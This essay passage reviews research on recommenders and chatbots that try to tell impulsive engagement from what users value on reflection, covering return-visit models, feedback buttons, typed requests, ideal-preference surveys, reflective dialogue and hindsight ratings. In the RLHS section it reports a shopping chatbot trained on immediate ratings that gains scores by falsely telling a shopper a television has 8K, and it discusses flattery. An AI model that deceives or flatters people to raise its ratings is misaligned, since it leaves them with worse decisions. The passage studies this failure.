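The method also outperformed the others on MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people chose from a list of recommendations, so the researchers simulated those choices. They also assumed that temptation had no effect on the ratings, estimated how tempting each film was on that basis, and treated the estimates as the truth when they compared methods. Although the films and ratings were real, the test couldn't show whether people's actual choices differ from their ratings in the way the model assumes.

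### Coming back to the app

An evening of mindless scrolling may bring someone back to an app an hour later, but perhaps not month after month. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, use this idea to infer value from return visits instead of clicks. In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user comes back:

$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t'<t}\Big[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\Big]$$

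Here λ(t) is the rate of visits at time t, μ is a constant background rate, and the sum covers all earlier visits t′. A session causes α₁ extra visits through its impulsive appeal and α₂ by being useful, and both numbers depend on what the user saw. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade, and the model assumes that the impulsive one fades faster.

In most of their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. Suppose time is in days and α₁ and α₂ are both 0.3. Right after a session, impulse adds 1.2 visits a day to the rate and usefulness adds 0.3. A day later, impulse adds only 0.02 and usefulness adds 0.11. A return is therefore mostly a sign of impulse if it comes quickly and of value if it comes later.

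Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data of this kind would separate the two effects. The proof assumes that the effects fade at different rates and that what users see doesn't depend on when they visited before. Many real feeds would violate the second assumption, because they respond to what a user did on the last visit. The method also needs a great deal of data. One set of tests used about a million sessions from a single simulated user, which would take someone who opened an app ten times a day about 280 years. The researchers suggest pooling data from people who behave alike.

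In a simulation with no real users, using data generated from the paper's own model, recommending by estimated usefulness achieved the highest possible utility. Recommending by engagement achieved only about half as much when the user's impulsive tastes conflicted even slightly with what was useful to them.

Habit is the main difficulty. A smoker may return to the same shop every morning for twenty years, and this method would probably treat the cigarettes as useful. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction and that users may keep returning to a platform that fails to meet their goals. In Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment, changes in social media habits lasted for weeks, long enough to be mistaken for value. The method could also undervalue something useful, since an app that helps someone quit smoking may lose its user as soon as it succeeds.

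Agarwal and colleagues cite evidence that people tend to stay longer with services they find useful. They expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide than clicks to what people endorse, which could be true even if return visits are misleading for many individuals.

### Asking for less

Users can also say directly that they don't want something. Twitter, for example, included a "See less often" button in its notifications about recommended tweets. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used clicks on this button to estimate how much each other action reveals about what a user values. They assumed that nobody clicks the button on a notification they value, and used that assumption to interpret the other actions.

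To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose users click the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value. If they open 400 notifications and click the button on 28, then 280 were unwanted and 120, or 30%, were valuable. But people often open a notification to find out whether they want it, which may make them more likely to use the button. If they click it on 20% of the unwanted notifications they open, the same 28 clicks imply that 140 were unwanted and 260, or 65%, were valuable.

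Milli and colleagues ran into this problem with three days of Twitter data. They began by assuming that users valued half of all notifications. In an early version of their model, a click on a notification lowered the probability that the user valued it to 32%. Once they allowed for people opening notifications before using the button, the figure rose to 65%. In the final model, the probability was 77% for watching a video, 84% for following a link, 93% for replying and 95% for staying on the tweet for more than 12 seconds.

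The researchers checked these results mainly by asking whether the order of the actions seemed reasonable. They didn't ask users what they valued. Some of the numbers also depend on rough guesses, such as the assumption that users valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those an algorithm picked.

The figure for replies looks too high as a measure of what people endorse because, as Milli and colleagues point out, people also reply in anger. The button can identify tweets that people dislike at the time, but people seldom ask for less of something while it tempts them. A person who lingers over celebrity gossip every night and regrets it every morning might never click the button, so the model would count the gossip as valuable. A button for positive feedback can also mislead, because users sometimes liked tweets just to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

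### Asking for something else

Few people use such buttons, and the buttons often have little effect, according to research that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, review. Their system instead lets users type requests, such as one for funny posts that aren't mean or one for no politics after 8 p.m. It adds a term for the request to the recommender's usual score:

$$\text{new score} = \text{usual score} + w \times \text{fit with the request}$$

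A language model can judge how well an item fits a request, but running it on every item would take too long, so the researchers trained a faster model on 220,000 simulated examples to imitate its judgments. The weight w sets how much the request counts relative to the user's past behavior, and either the platform or the user could choose it.

To test the system, 19 users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, spent eight minutes looking for films with a request box and filters for genre and decade, and another eight minutes with the filters alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the recommendations at 5.4 with the request box and 4.4 without it, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with the box and 14% without it, but the difference was not significant. The system also suggested fewer films they had already seen,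 5% compared with 15%.

The experiment had only 19 participants, so it could have missed a moderate change in engagement. Letterboxd users also tend to be film enthusiasts, who may be unusually good at describing what they want. Still, one participant left her request vague on purpose because she didn't want to "just be given exactly what I want". In Ellis and Huang's experiment, people's choices conveyed their preferences better than their written instructions did.

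A typed request isn't necessarily a reflective preference either. Someone exhausted at midnight can ask for mindless videos, and may be right to. A request for no politics after 8 p.m. has the advantage that the user makes it before being tempted, as with the time limits in Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's experiment. Carroll and colleagues didn't test whether people would keep to such a rule for weeks.

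### What people would like to want

A platform could also learn which preferences people wish they had. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked 898 people how much they would "actually" and "ideally" want to read each of 52 news articles. They then trained models to predict these answers for ten of the articles from a person's reactions to the other 42.

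In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 articles, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Depending on a random draw, this was the article the models predicted they would most actually want to read, the one they would most ideally want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers 2,504 people in the first two groups whose actual and ideal predictions pointed to different articles. Answers were on a seven-point scale except for the choice to read and the price:

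| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had chosen not to, so the later answers don't come only from people who found it appealing. The differences in the table were about the same whether or not people had chosen to read it.

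The two kinds of preference conflicted less than one might expect. Among people in the first group of 898 whose two predicted favorites differed, the ideal pick scored 15 points higher than the actual pick on ideal preference and only 4 points lower on actual preference, both measured on a 100-point scale. A platform that recommended the ideal pick might therefore match people's ideal preferences much better while matching their actual preferences only slightly worse.

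It is less clear that readers were better off. They enjoyed the ideal articles less, which is a loss to anyone who thinks enjoyment is part of a good life. The models recommended personal finance tips more often to people in the ideal group and a paternity scandal more often to those in the actual group, but participants answered as soon as they had finished reading, too early to measure benefits such as money saved. The word "ideally" also encourages respectable answers, so some people may have described the reader they thought they should be. Khambatta and colleagues recommended only a single article, and people might leave a feed full of worthy ones for another app, much as they left *Lawrence of Arabia* on the shelf.

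### Reflecting with a chatbot

Asking people for their ideal preference assumes that they already have one. For *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a chatbot that helps people work out what they think. Their first study used a simple game in which four characters share a grid and each owns an orchard. Participants watched examples of one character picking apples and explained whether its behavior was respectful.

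A language model then guessed which features the participant was using, such as whether the character stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others. The participant accepted or rejected these and could revise their definition of respect. Next, the system asked about the example it was least sure of. Finally, the language model used the whole conversation to predict which other behaviors that participant would call respectful.

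Among 21 participants, these predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective dialogue. This measure gives equal weight to respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. The 95% confidence interval for the gain was 5 to 13 percentage points. In a second study, nine people said what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. Accuracy rose from 53% to 65%, and the confidence interval for the gain was 4 to 27 points.

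Simpler methods sometimes did better. In the second study, small neural networks trained on 30 labeled examples from each participant reached 79%, though the dialogue used only six examples. In the first study, the same kind of network reached 59% with 30 examples, and one trained on everyone's pooled labels did no better than chance because participants disagreed so much about respect. Participants agreed more about the car.

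The dialogue may also have changed the preferences it was meant to discover. Several participants in the first study revised their idea of respect after reading the system's suggestions. They labeled the test examples after the dialogue, so the reflective version may have done better partly because it had access to the suggestions that influenced their labels. If people construct preferences as they deliberate, as Kanwal and Tran argue, some influence is unavoidable. But a company could write suggestions that steer users toward whatever suits it, and the users might sincerely endorse the result.

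Neither study involved temptation. Researchers could test whether reflection helps a system recognize impulses by having the same kind of conversation with people about their late-night viewing, then asking again a month later whether they still agree with the conclusions.

### Rating advice after the outcome

A person who rates a chatbot's advice immediately has to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome first. The two kinds of rating depend on different averages:

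$$\text{immediate rating: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U(s)] \qquad \text{hindsight rating: } \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U(s)]$$

U(s) is how useful the result is to the person if the true situation is s. The immediate rating uses b, the person's beliefs about the situation after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight rating uses P, a simulator's estimate of the situation, made without access to the conversation. The estimate may be wrong, but the chatbot can't improve its score by misleading the simulator.

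Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and none in the store has it. A suitable purchase at the lowest price is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the chatbot falsely says that one set has 8K and the shopper is 90% convinced, the purchase seems worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 but is really worth −1. With an honest chatbot, the shopper would buy nothing, which is worth 0. The shopper would therefore rate the lying chatbot higher than the honest one immediately, but lower in hindsight.

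Liang and colleagues trained one shopping chatbot on immediate ratings and another on hindsight ratings. They then had 200 people shop with one of the two, following instructions about what to look for. Participants rated the chatbot on a five-point scale before and after learning whether a purchase met the requirements, and buyers could return the item:

| Measure | Immediate training | Hindsight training |
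|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, although one left people much worse off. Training on shopping alone also seemed to have a small effect on flattery. On a test of sycophancy where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.69, the version trained on immediate ratings 0.70 and the one trained on hindsight ratings 0.67.

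The shoppers in the final test were real people, but a language model produced the training ratings by playing both shopper and judge, so the experiment doesn't show how well human hindsight ratings would work as training data. The shoppers also had a fixed goal, so their bad purchases resulted from false information, not from temptation or from being wrong about whether they wanted the product at all.

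To correct for impulses, a simulator would also have to predict how a person's feelings would change. For the angry employee with a resignation email, it would need to predict the manager's reply, the employee's finances and what the employee would think a month later. If its training data contained many stories of people who regretted quitting, it might predict regret too often. A chatbot trained on its predictions would discourage people like Emily from quitting, though her decision to leave her doctorate may have been a good one.

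### Writing the standard down

A developer can also write down how a system should treat people's impulses. In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic contrasts Claude with media and apps that hold people's attention at the expense of their long-term interests. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is. We return to such a person because we gain from it, not out of compulsion. Anthropic also accepts reliance on Claude if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so their reliance may be fine, but the situation is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

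This standard settles some questions that behavioral data can't. If a user comes back ten times a day, for example, Claude should not take the visits alone as proof that it is helping. Armstrong and Mindermann would call the standard a normative assumption. Because it is written down, outsiders can read and criticize it, whereas users of a video feed can't easily examine how much weight the feed gives to viewing time.

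Even with a written standard, Claude has to infer what a particular user would endorse on reflection, often from one conversation, and philosophers disagree about whether that question always has an answer. Training may also fail to produce the behavior the document describes. Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied conversations from December 2025, before Anthropic published the document, so their figures can't show whether it has helped.

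### Who pays and who decides

Using better signals costs companies money when their income depends on engagement. In the news experiment, people were almost a quarter less likely to choose the ideal article than the actual one. They said they would pay 35 cents a month more for the service, but saying so is easier than paying, and nearly half the participants in a pilot study wouldn't have paid anything. Khambatta and colleagues suspect that companies will resist the change without outside incentives. They suggest that policymakers encourage platforms to disclose what their algorithms optimize and let users adjust it.

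Users also give up something, mostly time and privacy. The reflective dialogue took an average of 16 minutes for one idea of respect in a game about apples, and 18 minutes for the self-driving car. Few people would do this for every app on their phone, and those with the least free time would probably do it least. Anwar and colleagues would need to survey users about what they do off the platform, which some users would rather keep private.

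Every method also gives someone the power to define value. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the designer exercises this power by choosing which button to treat as the fixed point. Anthropic wrote its own constitution, whereas Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate such norms. Anwar and colleagues deny that their recommender is paternalistic, arguing that it only chooses which of a user's two "selves" to serve. They suggest letting new users choose between it and an engagement-based feed, and predict that users would always choose their recommender if the two-self theory of temptation is right.

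That prediction may be right, but the timing of the question affects the answer. Someone setting up an account in the afternoon is making a plan, and might choose differently at midnight. A platform that counts only the afternoon choice has already given planning priority over impulse, but if it lets users switch instantly, the setting may offer little protection when they most want it.

Changes to Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's time limits took effect only the next day. As a compromise, a feed could delay changes to its users' written rules in the same way, which would protect a plan from one evening's temptation without making it permanent. The delay would sometimes hold back a good impulse. Waiting until the next morning would have made little difference for a decision like Emily's, but a person who wants to drop everything and watch a meteor shower can't wait a day.
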